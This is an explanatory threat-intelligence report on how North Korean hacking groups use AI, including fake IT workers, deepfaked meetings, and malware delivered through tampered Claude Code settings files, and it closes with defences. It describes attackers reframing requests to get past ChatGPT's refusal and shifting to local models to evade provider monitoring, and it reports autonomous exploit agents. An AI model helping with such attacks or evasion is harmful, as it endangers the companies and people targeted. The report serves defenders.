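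The best-supported explanation is that Lazarus used post-quantum encryption because it took little effort to add and the group has long tried to obstruct analysts. This explains both campaigns, whereas the need to protect a zero-day mainly explains the Dream Job wave. There is little direct evidence that Lazarus feared future quantum computers, since the tools it was protecting would probably be obsolete before those computers arrived. That judgement would change if researchers found that Lazarus had also used ML-KEM to protect the stolen documents.

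### What defenders can still detect

Browsers now make post-quantum connections routinely, so such a connection is not suspicious in itself, but an unusual form of one may be. Browsers typically send an ML-KEM-768 key and a short elliptic-curve key, which total 1,216 bytes. A bare ML-KEM-1024 exchange sends 1,568 bytes in each direction, or 2,092 characters if the program encodes the data as Base64 text. If a little-known program sends blocks of exactly this size to an unfamiliar server, a security team has reason to look more closely.

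Attackers can hide this clue with an outer layer of encryption, which conceals where the key begins and ends, or with random padding, which changes packet sizes. A company that has adopted the NSA's recommendations will also have legitimate ML-KEM-1024 traffic. Packet sizes are therefore more useful for checking a suspected computer than for raising alarms across a whole network.

Defenders can also search programs for traces of ML-KEM's mathematics. Many implementations contain a fixed table of 128 numbers that speeds up the polynomial arithmetic. Security software can look for this table in files and memory, although its exact form varies between libraries and a program can calculate it only when needed. Browsers and messaging apps may legitimately contain the table, so a match is more suspicious in a program presented as a PDF viewer, or in a block of memory that matches no file on the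 disk.

The malware's behaviour on the computer is usually a better clue than its encrypted traffic. Security Arsenal, which publishes detection rules for security teams, bases its Dream Job rules on the loader's behaviour. One rule raises an alert when a PDF viewer or office program starts a tool for running scripts, which ordinary documents rarely need. Ampcus Cyber recommends looking for a signed PDF viewer that loads the malicious library, and for programs that turn off Windows event logging or reset Smart App Control.

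FudModule's attack on event records creates a gap that defenders can notice. If a computer that normally sends thousands of records an hour to a central server suddenly sends almost none while still in use, the server can raise an alert. The infected computer can't easily suppress the alert because it comes from the server. Records sent earlier may show which program was running when the gap began. A faulty update can cause a similar gap, so the security team still has to examine the computer.

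Microsoft's August update stops this exploit even if the encrypted delivery succeeds. It doesn't remove MISTPEN, which can run without full control of Windows, but the attackers would need another flaw to get FudModule into the core of the system. For companies that can't update every computer at once, Ampcus Cyber identifies those running Windows 11 versions 24H2 and 25H2 as the priority.

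## AI in false identities and job interviews

The fake job seekers in Operation FlashHole only needed to persuade someone to open their website. North Korea's undercover remote workers, the cluster called Famous Chollima, invent applicants to actually get hired. Those who succeed write software, answer emails and join meetings under their false identities.

### How the wages reach Pyongyang

The North Korean government controls thousands of these IT workers and takes an estimated 85–90% of their earnings, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), an alert of 13 October. A worker paid $100,000 would therefore keep $10,000 to $15,000. Estimates of the total income differ widely. Fortune cites an FBI estimate of between hundreds of millions and $1 billion over five years, whereas the US Treasury puts it at nearly $800 million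 for 2024 alone, as Hyde (2026) reports in *FBI*. The agencies may be counting different kinds of income.

A worker typically applies with a stolen American identity. The employer posts a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper plugs it in and leaves it running. The worker controls it from abroad, but the employer's records show an ordinary American home connection. A house full of such machines is called a laptop farm. Christina Chapman ran one in Arizona, and a US court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. Prosecutors said her operation had deceived 309 American companies and earned more than $17 million. The FBI reports that the teams now use more farms with fewer laptops in each, so that losing one does less damage. According to Sekoia, they launder the money through cryptocurrency exchanges and direct trades between individuals to get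 it home.

Workers hired under false identities get a laptop and a password on their first day, without having to break into the company. Many of them simply do the job for the salary. Okta sells login systems to companies, so it sees many of these workers' accounts. Its *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (April 2025) still described spying and extortion as outliers among the known cases.

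The FBI's alert states that the workers almost always take data out of the company, because most of them must record their screens to prove to their managers that they are working. The recordings may contain source code or customer records even if nobody meant to steal them. Some workers also steal data deliberately. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean IT Workers Holding Data Hostage for Extortion, FBI Warns* describes a contractor who copied confidential data almost immediately after starting work in mid-2024, then threatened to publish it unless the former employer paid. A hacking team could also use a worker's access to get in without a fake CV or a browser flaw.

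### What the AI companies saw

OpenAI and Anthropic can read what suspicious users ask their chatbots, which gives them an unusually direct view of the scheme. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes a first group of banned accounts whose behaviour resembled the North Korean scheme. Their users had asked for cover stories for avoiding video calls or working at odd hours, according to OpenAI's findings as quoted by Anvilogic.

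In June 2025, OpenAI published a second case study under the same title. This time it could distinguish two kinds of user. The core operators tried to automate writing CVs, each matched to a job advert and an invented person. They also drafted adverts for helpers and looked for ways to make a company laptop appear to be in the right country. The other users seemed to be contractors, some perhaps in Africa, who filled in applications and wrote to the core operators about their pay. Between them, the two groups also asked for help with coding tests and live interview questions, which ChatGPT answered on the basis of the invented CV.

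OpenAI could not determine the users' nationality or how many of them got a job. Later evidence supports its guess about African contractors. The FBI reported in October 2026 that North Korean teams were hiring freelancers in West Africa and South Asia to apply for jobs and attend interviews.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, covers what happens after the worker is hired. About 80% of the activity it found was consistent with someone already in a job. By subject, the use of its model Claude divided as follows:

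| Subject | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Building the visible parts of websites and apps | 61% |
| General programming and scripts | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Server-side programming | 3% |

Anthropic concluded that the users could not write code, fix bugs or even communicate professionally without Claude. Its reconstructed examples include a user asking how to check whether a programming language was installed, and another puzzled by a colleague's cheerful message about a picnic. Anthropic contrasts these users with earlier North Korean IT workers, who spent years training at elite universities such as Kim Chaek University of Technology. The need for that training limited how many workers the state could send out, and Anthropic thinks AI has removed the limit.

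The examples suggest that some of the workers were beginners. Chat records cannot establish the conclusion about all of them, because someone who asks for help may have been able to do the work alone. Skilled programmers also give routine work to AI, and a worker who never used Claude would not appear in Anthropic's data. Anthropic's statement that the workers kept jobs at Fortune 500 companies comes from public reporting, not from the accounts it examined.

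The Record reported that Okta saw North Korean workers and their helpers use AI to translate speech and text and to keep up with several jobs at once. CrowdStrike found the workers using chatbots to answer colleagues on Slack and draft emails, Fortune reported in August 2025. Microsoft, which suspended 3,000 of the workers' email accounts, reported in June 2025 that the workers used a face-swapping program to put their own pictures on stolen identity documents.

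### A different face in the interview

Software can also replace a face during a live call. It locates the eyes, mouth and outline of the face in each webcam frame, draws another person's face over them and sends the result to the meeting program as if it came from the camera. One person could use it to interview twice for the same job.

The FBI (2025) warned in January that North Korean workers had used face-swapping software in video interviews. CrowdStrike considered this "very likely", having seen them search for face-swapping apps and pay premium prices for deepfake services. Paying for such services shows an intent to use them, but not that they fooled an interviewer. Neither organisation has published a count of altered interviews, so it is hard to say how common they are.

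The teams can also simply send someone who interviews well. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a young woman's first weeks in a North Korean cell that McKenzie, an independent researcher, had talked his way into. She had no technical skills and had never been to an interview, but the cell had chosen her for her spoken English. Within days she was on a call with a client's chief executive. She used her own face, so a check for face-swapping software would have found nothing. Operatives already working for the same client did the technical work.

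### The forged military identity card

Investigators could name the AI tool behind the false identity card that Kimsuky sent in July 2025, which is rare. According to Genians' *AI-Driven Deepfake-Based Military ID Forgery APT Campaign* (2025), Kimsuky's email appeared to come from a South Korean military institution and used a sender address that closely imitated the institution's own. It asked the recipient to review a draft design for employee identity cards. A link led to a compressed file with the recipient's real name in its title.

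The file contained a disguised shortcut instead of a picture. Opening the shortcut made the computer contact the attackers' server, which sent back the picture of the card and a malicious script. The recipient saw a plausible draft while the script installed further malware disguised as an update for Hancom Office, a South Korean word-processing package.

Genians thought that AI had made the card because the picture's metadata identified ChatGPT as its source and a commercial deepfake detector gave a 98% probability that the image was fake. The metadata are the stronger evidence, since an attacker has little reason to add ChatGPT's label to a genuine photograph. ChatGPT normally refuses to copy a military identity card, so Genians suspects that the attackers presented their request as a harmless sample design.

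AI played a limited part in this attack, because the computer downloaded the forged card only after the recipient had opened the shortcut. The email, the imitation address and the use of the recipient's name persuaded the recipient to open it. The card probably helped to prevent suspicion afterwards.

In an earlier attack, in February 2025, the attackers posed as a research organisation and sent what looked like an article submission. Genians found the same method of disguising the code and the same two oddly spelled labels in the scripts, but mentions no AI-generated picture in that attack. The group evidently added the picture to a working method it already had. The shared labels also helped to link the attacks, and Genians (2025) named Kimsuky as the group responsible in a press release a day after the technical report.

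### The meeting with no one in it

BlueNoroff, the part of Lazarus that specialises in theft, has faked whole video meetings. The best-documented example is an attack on a North American cryptocurrency company, which Arctic Wolf investigated in *BlueNoroff Uses ClickFix, Fileless PowerShell, and AI-Generated Fake Zoom Meetings*.

The attackers posed as the head of the legal department at a consulting firm and arranged a meeting about five months in advance. On 23 January 2026, the victim clicked a link that closely resembled a Zoom address and reached a web page that imitated a Zoom meeting. The other participants were recordings and still pictures, and the page highlighted a different one as the speaker every few seconds. After eight seconds, a notice about outdated software appeared, with a fake fix designed to make the victim run the attackers' code. The attackers controlled the computer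 within five minutes of the first click and kept access for 66 days.

Meanwhile, the page secretly sent the victim's webcam picture to the attackers, who could use it in the next fake meeting. Kaspersky's *BlueNoroff targets executives on Windows and macOS using AI-driven tools* (October 2025) had already described this reuse. In those attacks, the supposed fault was in the sound, which would also explain to the victim why nobody on screen replied.

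Arctic Wolf recovered more than 950 files from the attackers' server and identified 100 further targets in over 20 countries, nearly half of them chief executives or founders. Eight of the files were certainly AI-generated, because they still carried OpenAI's signed record of origin. One was an icon for the meeting page, and the other seven were portraits named after real people, each with a video file of the same name.

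Arctic Wolf concluded from those pairs that the attackers had put the generated faces on recordings of a person nodding and gesturing. This is plausible but less certain than the finding about the portraits, because the only AI system Arctic Wolf detected was ChatGPT's image generator, which does not animate faces in video. The video files' metadata otherwise show only ordinary editing programs. Converting a video often removes such metadata, so the attackers may have used another tool that left no trace.

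Google's evidence for a similar attack is weaker. *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) describes an attack by UNC1069, Google's name for a group that overlaps with BlueNoroff. The victim was contacted from a cryptocurrency executive's hijacked Telegram account and invited to a fake Zoom call. The victim reported seeing a deepfake of another company's chief executive, but the investigators recovered nothing that could confirm it. A genuine recording of an earlier victim, replayed at poor quality, might have looked just as odd.

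Stolen footage may be more convincing than AI-generated video, since it shows a real person whom the victim may have met. Arctic Wolf found real video of 36 of the 100 targets on the server. AI helped the attackers add other participants whom they had not yet filmed. Anyone invited to such a meeting can guard against both kinds of fake by opening Zoom or Teams directly instead of through the link, and by phoning the other person on a number they already have. A request to paste a command into the computer to fix a call is a good reason to leave it.

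### Could the scheme work without AI?

North Korea's remote-work schemes operated for years without AI. In December 2024, American prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans over an operation that had earned at least $88 million between 2017 and 2023. Chapman's laptop farm dated from 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Earlier workers had other methods for most of the tasks that workers now give to AI, and many of those methods remain in use.

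| Task | Method that needs no generative AI | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| CV and work history | Copied text and website templates | Separate CVs for each advert, in bulk |
| Portrait or identity card | Stolen photographs and image editing | Generated portraits and swapped faces |
| Interview | A fluent colleague or paid stand-in | Live answers, translation and altered video |
| Daily work | Trained programmers or cheap freelancers | Code, emails and replies to colleagues |

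AI has probably made the scheme cheaper to run. A worker who finishes a day's programming in half the time can take a second job, and clumsy writers can pass as fluent. CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that the workers had infiltrated in the year to mid-2025, up 220%. AI cannot explain the whole rise, because employers had also become better at recognising the workers after repeated FBI warnings, and the teams were recruiting more helpers.

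According to the FBI's 2026 alert, North Korean teams now win jobs and then pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the work. This casts further doubt on the idea that AI has completely replaced skill, because the teams would have less reason to share the money if a beginner with a chatbot could reliably satisfy an employer.

North Korean workers also pay for help that no language model can supply, since a real person with a clean record can pass checks that a generated face would fail. According to the FBI, people lend applicants their long-standing social media accounts, receive parcels for them, appear on camera in their place and even give fingerprints or urine samples. Security Alliance found North Korean workers recruiting strangers online to get accounts that had already passed an identity check.

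A better estimate of AI's effect would require comparing how many jobs each worker held, and how long each job lasted, before and after chatbots became common. Seized laptops and payment records could provide this data, but chat logs can't because they cover only workers who used the chatbot.

### What employers can check

Some forgeries are still crude. In a case that the security company Huntress investigated in 2026, two employees of the same company had supplied photographs of Chinese identity cards with the same validity dates and street. Both photographs showed identical damage on the back because they were pictures of one card, according to IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026). Each image might have passed on its own, but comparing new documents with those already on file takes little effort and needs no deepfake detector.

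The five suspected workers in Huntress' cases held jobs in IT, sales and marketing, and medicine, so a company that questions only its software applicants will miss some. In February 2026, an Australian partner of Huntress became suspicious of three of them, all supposedly Chinese. Six months of login records showed that they had connected through services that hide a user's location, and that their activity peaked at 9 a.m. Pyongyang time. That is 8 a.m. in China, so the peak alone was consistent with their story. However, fewer than half of their actions fell within their expected working hours.

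Employers can also look for remote control of the laptop. Programs such as AnyDesk and TeamViewer leave obvious traces. Many workers avoid these programs by having a helper attach a small device that transmits the screen and imitates a keyboard and mouse, so the computer behaves as if someone were sitting at it. Huntress identified such devices from the computers' records of USB connections.

The FBI advises companies to combine such clues, since no single one is reliable. An invented example shows why. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 remote employees are North Korean, and that each clue appears independently at these rates:

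- 90% of the North Koreans and 10% of the others hide their location
- 80% and 10% work at unexpected hours
- 80% and 2% have a remote-control device or program

The first clue would flag 18 North Koreans and 998 honest employees. Requiring the second as well would leave about 14 North Koreans and 100 honest employees, and requiring all three would leave about 12 and two. The company would then have a short list worth investigating, but it would have missed eight of the 20 North Koreans. Real clues are less independent than this, because an honest employee who is travelling may well hide their location and also work odd hours. The real short list would therefore contain more innocent people than in this example, and the company should talk to everyone on it before it acts.

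For initial identity checks, the FBI recommends E-Verify, a US government service that compares an employee's details with official records, along with passports and live verification. These checks make fraud harder, but they can also fail because a stolen identity belongs to a real person and can match the records. The FBI also warns against rejecting applicants because their names appear on lists of known aliases. Such rejections block qualified people and may harm victims of identity theft a second time.

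No controlled trial has measured how many North Korean applicants these checks stop. According to the FBI, the teams now pay more helpers, partly because employers have become better at detecting the applicants, and every helper takes a share of the wages and could talk to the police. This change is the best sign that the checks have some effect.

Employers can make stand-ins more expensive to use by checking that the same person turns up each time. Hiring someone to attend an interview at the office, collect the laptop there and then discuss the work on camera every week costs much more than hiring someone for a single interview or laptop pickup. Employees who live far away would need another arrangement, such as an identity check at a local office, because requiring them to travel would exclude many of the honest people the company wants to hire.

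## AI in writing malware and running intrusions

Kimsuky, the North Korean group that mainly collects political intelligence, installed AI programs on a server that it also used to control infected computers. Genians discovered this by tracking the group's servers and analysing their logs for months. The finding reached the press on 10 August 2026, and TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* presented the setup as a way to avoid monitoring by AI companies. A model that runs on the hackers' own machine doesn't need to send their requests to a company that could read them and close their accounts.

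Kimsuky could do this because several companies publish large language models (LLMs) as files that anyone can download. The group had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, which are programs that run LLMs, although TechRadar calls them LLMs. Genians did not name the models. Ollama alone can run models from Meta, Mistral, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so its presence is little evidence of which one the hackers chose.

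### What Kimsuky used and what it only collected

| Tool or material | Trace that Genians found | Stage it had reached |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated decoy documents | Uniform design and signs of automated production | Real attacks |
| ChatGPT | A question that the hackers pasted into it | Preparation |
| Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant | A record of the hackers checking test data in it | Development and testing |
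| Ollama | Key files that the program creates when it first starts | At least one launch |
| GPT4All | A database for searching the user's own documents | Set-up |
| Msty | Program files in two places | Installation |
| Libraries for building AI agents | Stored software packages | Collection |
| Whisper, which turns speech into text | Compressed copies and a Korean tutorial | Collection and study |

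The decoys are the clearest link between AI and real attacks. As in the attack with the forged identity card, victims opened a disguised shortcut, which displayed a harmless PDF while malicious commands ran in the background. The group used to reuse stolen documents as decoys. Since early 2026 it has repeatedly used PDFs about cryptocurrency, investment and game development that Genians believes were generated by AI, so it no longer needs to steal a suitable document first.

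Two of the PDFs listed python-docx, a library for creating Word documents from code, as their author. One was dated 5:00:04 a.m. on 11 March and the other 5:00:44 a.m. on 24 March. The similar times suggest that a program produced both on a schedule, which doesn't require AI. Genians also noticed that the headings contained emoji and the layouts resembled the default designs of AI document services. These features are better evidence of AI, though a template could also explain them, as with FlashHole's portfolio site.

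The GPT4All database relates to retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. A spy could use this method to get answers from thousands of stolen files without reading them all. Genians considers the database direct evidence that the hackers tried to connect their own documents to a model. The database does not show whether those documents were stolen files or a few harmless ones used for a test.

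The hackers' use of Cursor doesn't prove that its AI wrote their information-stealing script. They used the program to look at data from a test of the script, and the test matched the behaviour of the malware in the real attacks. But Cursor also works as an ordinary text editor, so they could have opened the file without using its AI.

Genians found no sign that Kimsuky had trained its own model. The logs contained neither the large datasets needed for training nor the files that training produces. They contained many saved Korean web pages explaining how to add existing models to programs written in C#, a language the group already used. Genians therefore considers the work to be at the research and learning stage. Its director, Moon Jong-hyun, went further, telling Edaily that state hackers were building these environments to integrate AI into their actual attacks. The logs support his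 claim only as a description of what Kimsuky wants to do.

The hackers also hadn't completely moved away from AI companies. One of them typed a question in Korean about turning off a reporting feature in Microsoft Defender, the security program built into Windows, translated it into English with Google Translate and pasted it into ChatGPT. Genians repeated the translation and got the same English sentence. Another translated request was to check whether some material exposed passwords or the recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets. It included an instruction to do the analysis in detail, "not haphazardly", and ended with thanks. The wording would suit a chatbot, but no record shows that the hacker sent it to one.

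Some of the Korean text used North Korean spellings, which the writer kept even after correcting other mistakes, and this supports the attribution. In *THE OFFLINE TURN*, the blogger cyberwarrior76 treats the findings as credible but uncorroborated. To check them, another company would need access to the same logs or to another Kimsuky server.

### MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE and its victims' coding assistants

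Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) reports that MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a group Google suspects is North Korean, attacked cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe and delivered malware through AI tools its victims already used. SecurityWeek identifies the group as UNC1069, which has been linked to the fake Zoom call with a supposed deepfake of a chief executive.

The attackers first created fake recruiter profiles on job sites. Cornelißen's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026) reports that Google considered the profile pictures recognisably AI-generated. The fake recruiters sent targets to fake meeting pages like BlueNoroff's, which presented a script as the fix for a technical fault. The script ran further code that prepared the computer for the next stage of the attack. EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into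 Malware Route* (2026) reports that Google judged that an LLM had probably written this further code.

After that, the attackers reached the organisations' internal code repositories and changed a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. When a programmer next opened the project in Claude Code, the assistant downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME. A programmer who had never spoken to the fake recruiter could be infected by working on the same project as someone who had.

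Programmers let coding assistants read and edit a project's files and run commands to test the result, which makes the assistants much more useful than if they only returned text for a person to use or ignore. An assistant usually has the same access rights as the person who started it, so malware that starts through the assistant can reach whatever that person can, including source code, passwords and perhaps the systems that move customers' money.

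The second part of the attack was the settings file. Claude Code lets a team store its settings with the project so that everyone works in the same way, and those settings can include commands that run automatically. Cornelißen points out that an attacker needs no software flaw to abuse this feature, only permission to change the project. The attackers also did not need to trick the AI model into doing anything harmful, because these commands run without the model issuing them.

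*North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) describes the attacks as an evolution in North Korea's weaponisation of generative AI. However, abusing the assistant required little skill with AI. Programmers' tools have long run commands stored with a project, such as those that build the finished program, and attackers have often hidden malware in these commands. Coding assistants give attackers another place to hide it, which many security teams have not yet learned to check.

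The attackers also tried to avoid notice by naming their GitHub access tokens after Microsoft Copilot, another AI assistant. A token works like a password that a program uses. An administrator reviewing a long list of tokens might expect one with that name and leave it alone.

Other researchers have found flaws in coding assistants. Ankura describes a set that affected Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and several competitors, and let a malicious project run commands without the programmer's approval. The flaws came from how the assistants handled settings for Git, the system that records changes to code, not from the AI models. Nothing connects them to MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE.

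### Malware that analysts think AI wrote

Google's judgement about the MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE scripts is one of several like it. In January 2026, Check Point Research described a backdoor that Konni, another North Korean group, used against blockchain developers. Check Point concluded that AI had written the backdoor, a script in PowerShell (a language for automating work in Windows), because it opened with a clear description of what it did, divided its tasks into neat sections and included a comment showing the user where to put their project identifier.

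That comment is the best clue in the script. A programmer working alone has no reason to explain to "you" where your identifier goes, as a chatbot would when answering a request. But online tutorials also address the reader as "you", and hackers copy from them. As with the text of FlashHole's web pages, an online search for the wording can test whether the comment was copied.

Comments that explain every step are weaker evidence that AI wrote the code. Language models add them freely, while malware authors tend to write few because comments help analysts who capture the code. But students, careful professionals and programmers whose employers require it also comment heavily, and North Korea trains many of its hackers at universities. Neat structure is similarly weak evidence, since free tools can tidy anyone's code automatically. Emoji in the messages a script displays were unusual in malware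 before chatbots, though people use them too.

Mistakes can also suggest that a language model wrote the code. Models sometimes call functions that don't exist or cite an invented reference number for a real security flaw. A human programmer rarely invents a plausible function name and leaves it in, because the program fails the first time it runs. For the same reason, attackers tend to fix such mistakes before an attack.

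Several of these signs together are stronger evidence than one, though not by as much as their number suggests. A chatbot asked only to tidy and annotate a program designed entirely by a person will produce detailed comments, consistent names and neat sections all at once. The signs also appear mainly in scripts, which attackers distribute as readable text. Compilers convert most large malware programs into processor instructions and discard the comments.

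Attackers can also manipulate the signs of AI use by deleting comments, which takes seconds, or by adding chatty ones to human-written code to mislead analysts. Analysts therefore find AI use most easily among hackers who are careless or don't mind being noticed.

### Three kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | If the model runs locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company's account records | What users asked, when, and whether the model answered | Whether the answer worked in an attack, and what the users did elsewhere | No record exists |
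| An attacker's exposed server | Which tools the group had, and sometimes how it used them | Whether other teams or servers did the same | Traces may remain |
| Traces in malware | That a model probably wrote part of the code | Which model, how much it contributed, and whether a person could have done it | The traces remain |

According to NK News, Google's account records showed early in 2025 that at least nine North Korean groups were using its Gemini model for work that included researching targets and developing malicious code. Only an AI company can make such a count, and only for its own customers. It must also infer who those customers are, usually from internet addresses, payments and the content of their requests.

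Criminals now break into organisations' AI accounts and resell the access, a practice Google calls LLMjacking. In one case, according to Cornelißen, attackers sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. If a North Korean hacker bought such access, the AI company's records would list the victim as the customer. The requests could still reveal the hacker, but the company would have to notice them among the victim's normal work.

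An exposed server can reveal evidence that no AI company sees, as it did in the Kimsuky case. Investigators get this evidence only when hackers make a mistake, so it tends to come from the less careful ones. It also mixes what hackers planned with what they did, since people never open much of the software they download.

Any security company with a copy of the malware can examine the code for traces of AI use and disagree with the first analyst, while outsiders have to take an AI company's summary of its private records largely on trust.

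The strongest cases combine two kinds of evidence. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes Earth Krahang, a Chinese-aligned group that used generative AI to improve a publicly available attack on a WordPress plug-in. The group had also installed Trae, an AI coding tool from ByteDance, on its command server. An innocent explanation would have to account for both findings. The Kimsuky case would have a similar match if a script with signs of AI authorship also appeared in the Cursor records.

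Because hackers can run AI models on their own machines, evidence from AI companies' account bans is misleading as well as incomplete. If a company bans 50 North Korean accounts one year and finds only ten the next, the bans may have worked, or the hackers may have moved to local models. If they moved, the remaining users would probably be the less cautious ones, so the company could also start to underestimate how skilled the hackers are.

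### New abilities or more of the old ones?

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in September 2026 that "all threat actors" can now be assumed to use AI in some way and to have benefited from it, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Few analysts would dispute this, but they disagree about whether AI gives North Korean hackers new abilities or lets them do the same things faster and to more people.

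Google has changed its description of how attackers use AI more than once. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, reported that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains to malware that uses AI while it runs. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, again described productivity gains, in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. Mitchell (2026), in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*, reports that Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, cited scale, speed and sophistication in April. At that time, Google had not yet widely seen mass attacks run entirely by AI agents.

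Evidence that AI gives attackers new abilities grew stronger during the rest of the year. In May, Google Cloud described PROMPTSPY, malware that uses a model to interpret what is happening on the victim's computer and generate commands in response. Ordinary malware can only follow prewritten instructions or wait for an operator. The same month, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). They planned to use it on a large scale, but their own errors probably hindered them. ITPro describes another case, in which attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system and then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours.

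In November, Google found a program called exploit_agent on an exposed server. It was configured to compare software before and after a security fix, identify the flaw the fix had closed, write an attack and launch it without human direction. EconoTimes notes that Google had established the program's configuration but had not verified that this copy had carried out those steps. Google's companion post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), nonetheless said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and promoted the company's own AI defences.

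None of these four cases is known to be the work of North Korean hackers. Google described the zero-day's developers as criminals and did not link exploit_agent to any group. According to Cornelißen, comments in exploit_agent's configuration were in Russian and its targets were mainly French media and education websites. The cases show what hackers can now do with AI, and North Korean groups could presumably do the same, but the cases are not evidence that they already have.

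The North Korean evidence suggests that AI has increased the speed and volume of attacks more than it has changed their methods. Genians found that Kimsuky still broke into computers much as it had for years, by sending disguised shortcuts and running PowerShell scripts. AI mainly improved the documents shown to victims. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE used fake recruiters and fake meetings, as North Korean hackers had before. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) describes a very active group that uses AI to "industrialize" attacks on developers of cryptocurrency software. Hutchins links the group to the North Korean state with high confidence.

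Hutchins suspects that this group began as false IT workers and later turned to malware. If its members couldn't have written the malware without AI, then AI gave them a new ability, even though other North Korean teams had long had it. The argument is plausible, because a chatbot can supply the hacking knowledge that an ordinary programmer lacks. A comparison of the members' work before and after they began using AI would make it more convincing, since some false IT workers are competent programmers who could have learned to write malware without AI.

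Volume can also change the outcome of a campaign without any new ability. Suppose that a deceptive message has a 0.5% chance of getting hackers into any one cryptocurrency company, and that the attempts are independent. With 100 targets, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

With 1,000 targets, the chance of at least one success is more than 99%. A group that can write ten times as many good messages therefore goes from probably failing to almost certainly succeeding, without becoming more skilled. In practice, attempts become less effective as companies warn one another, and someone still has to exploit each success.

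AI may make the biggest difference next in analyzing stolen data. Spies often steal more than they have time to read. Genians warns that Kimsuky could use document search on stolen files and speech recognition on recorded calls to find the valuable parts automatically. Translators and analysts can already do this work in small amounts. Doing it for every file would let the group find information it already has but would otherwise miss, which is arguably more than a gain in speed. So far, the logs show preparation for such a system but not a finished one.

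### Large thefts are not proof of AI use

On 24 September 2026, thieves took $351.6 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Bitget. The company's head said North Korean hackers were probably responsible, according to *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget* (Reddy, 2026). This attribution gives no reason to credit AI with the theft, because North Korean hackers were robbing exchanges long before they had language models.

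The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing more than $6 billion from Binance on or around 29 October. The headline of *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) presents AI use as a fact. But according to the article, nobody has confirmed it, and security experts inferred it from how complex and precise recent attacks had become.

Investigators believe the Binance thieves got in through a software engineer's laptop, from which they could reach the systems that process withdrawals. AI may have helped them research the engineer or write a convincing message. But the FBI attributes the attack to TraderTraitor, the group it also blames for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, so these hackers had shown such precision before. Researchers also mentioned face-to-face meetings with targets, which require a person.

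The amount stolen is poor evidence too, because it depends mostly on how much money the compromised system controls. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, said North Korea took about as much in that one evening as in the previous six years, but the same break-in at a smaller exchange would have looked far less remarkable.

According to EconoTimes, Google counted an average of 11 zero-day exploits a month in 2026 up to August, compared with eight a month in 2025. It counted 22 in August alone. AI may well explain part of the rise, but the count covers attackers of every kind, and a few campaigns or better detection can cause a one-month spike.

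### Closing accounts and limiting assistants

AI companies can close hackers' accounts and use what they learn to recognise later ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards after each case and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. Google has also disabled accounts and fed its findings into its models' safety systems, according to SecurityBrief US.

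A banned user can open another account, buy stolen access or run a model locally. Banned hackers still lose time and their saved work. If they run a model locally, they can't use commercial models offered only as an online service, and they need suitable hardware and someone who can maintain it. The tutorials on Kimsuky's server suggest that the group was still learning how to run models locally.

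Sharing intelligence matters because hackers use several services, and just closing an account on one of them may leave the malware running. If one company finds a North Korean group asking for help with a particular script, another can look for the same script among its own users, and security firms can look for it on their customers' computers.

Organisations that pay for AI can make stolen access less useful. Some victims of LLMjacking have lost more than $100,000 a day. Cornelißen recommends setting spending alerts, capping spending on each access key and restricting keys to the models they need. A cap of a few hundred dollars a day would stop a thief from running up a large bill, though a hacker who asks only a few questions could stay below it.

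Coding assistants need limits on what they can access. A company can run them in an isolated environment that contains the project but no wallet keys, customer data or passwords for live systems. Requiring approval before each command also helps, but programmers who see dozens of requests a day soon approve them without reading them. The flaws that Ankura describes bypassed approval altogether, but isolation would still have limited the damage because the malware could have stolen only what was in the environment.

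The same environment can restrict internet access to the few sites the project needs. If an assistant then tried to fetch a backdoor from an unfamiliar server, the attempt would fail and give the security team something to investigate. The restriction is less effective against groups such as Kimsuky that store their malware on GitHub.

Teams should review changes to an assistant's settings as carefully as changes to the program itself. Cornelißen suggests making named people responsible for those files, closely checking commands that download or run something, and searching existing projects for commands that nobody recognises. A second person should approve each change. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE had enough access to change its victims' projects, and an attacker with one programmer's account could otherwise approve the change as that programmer.

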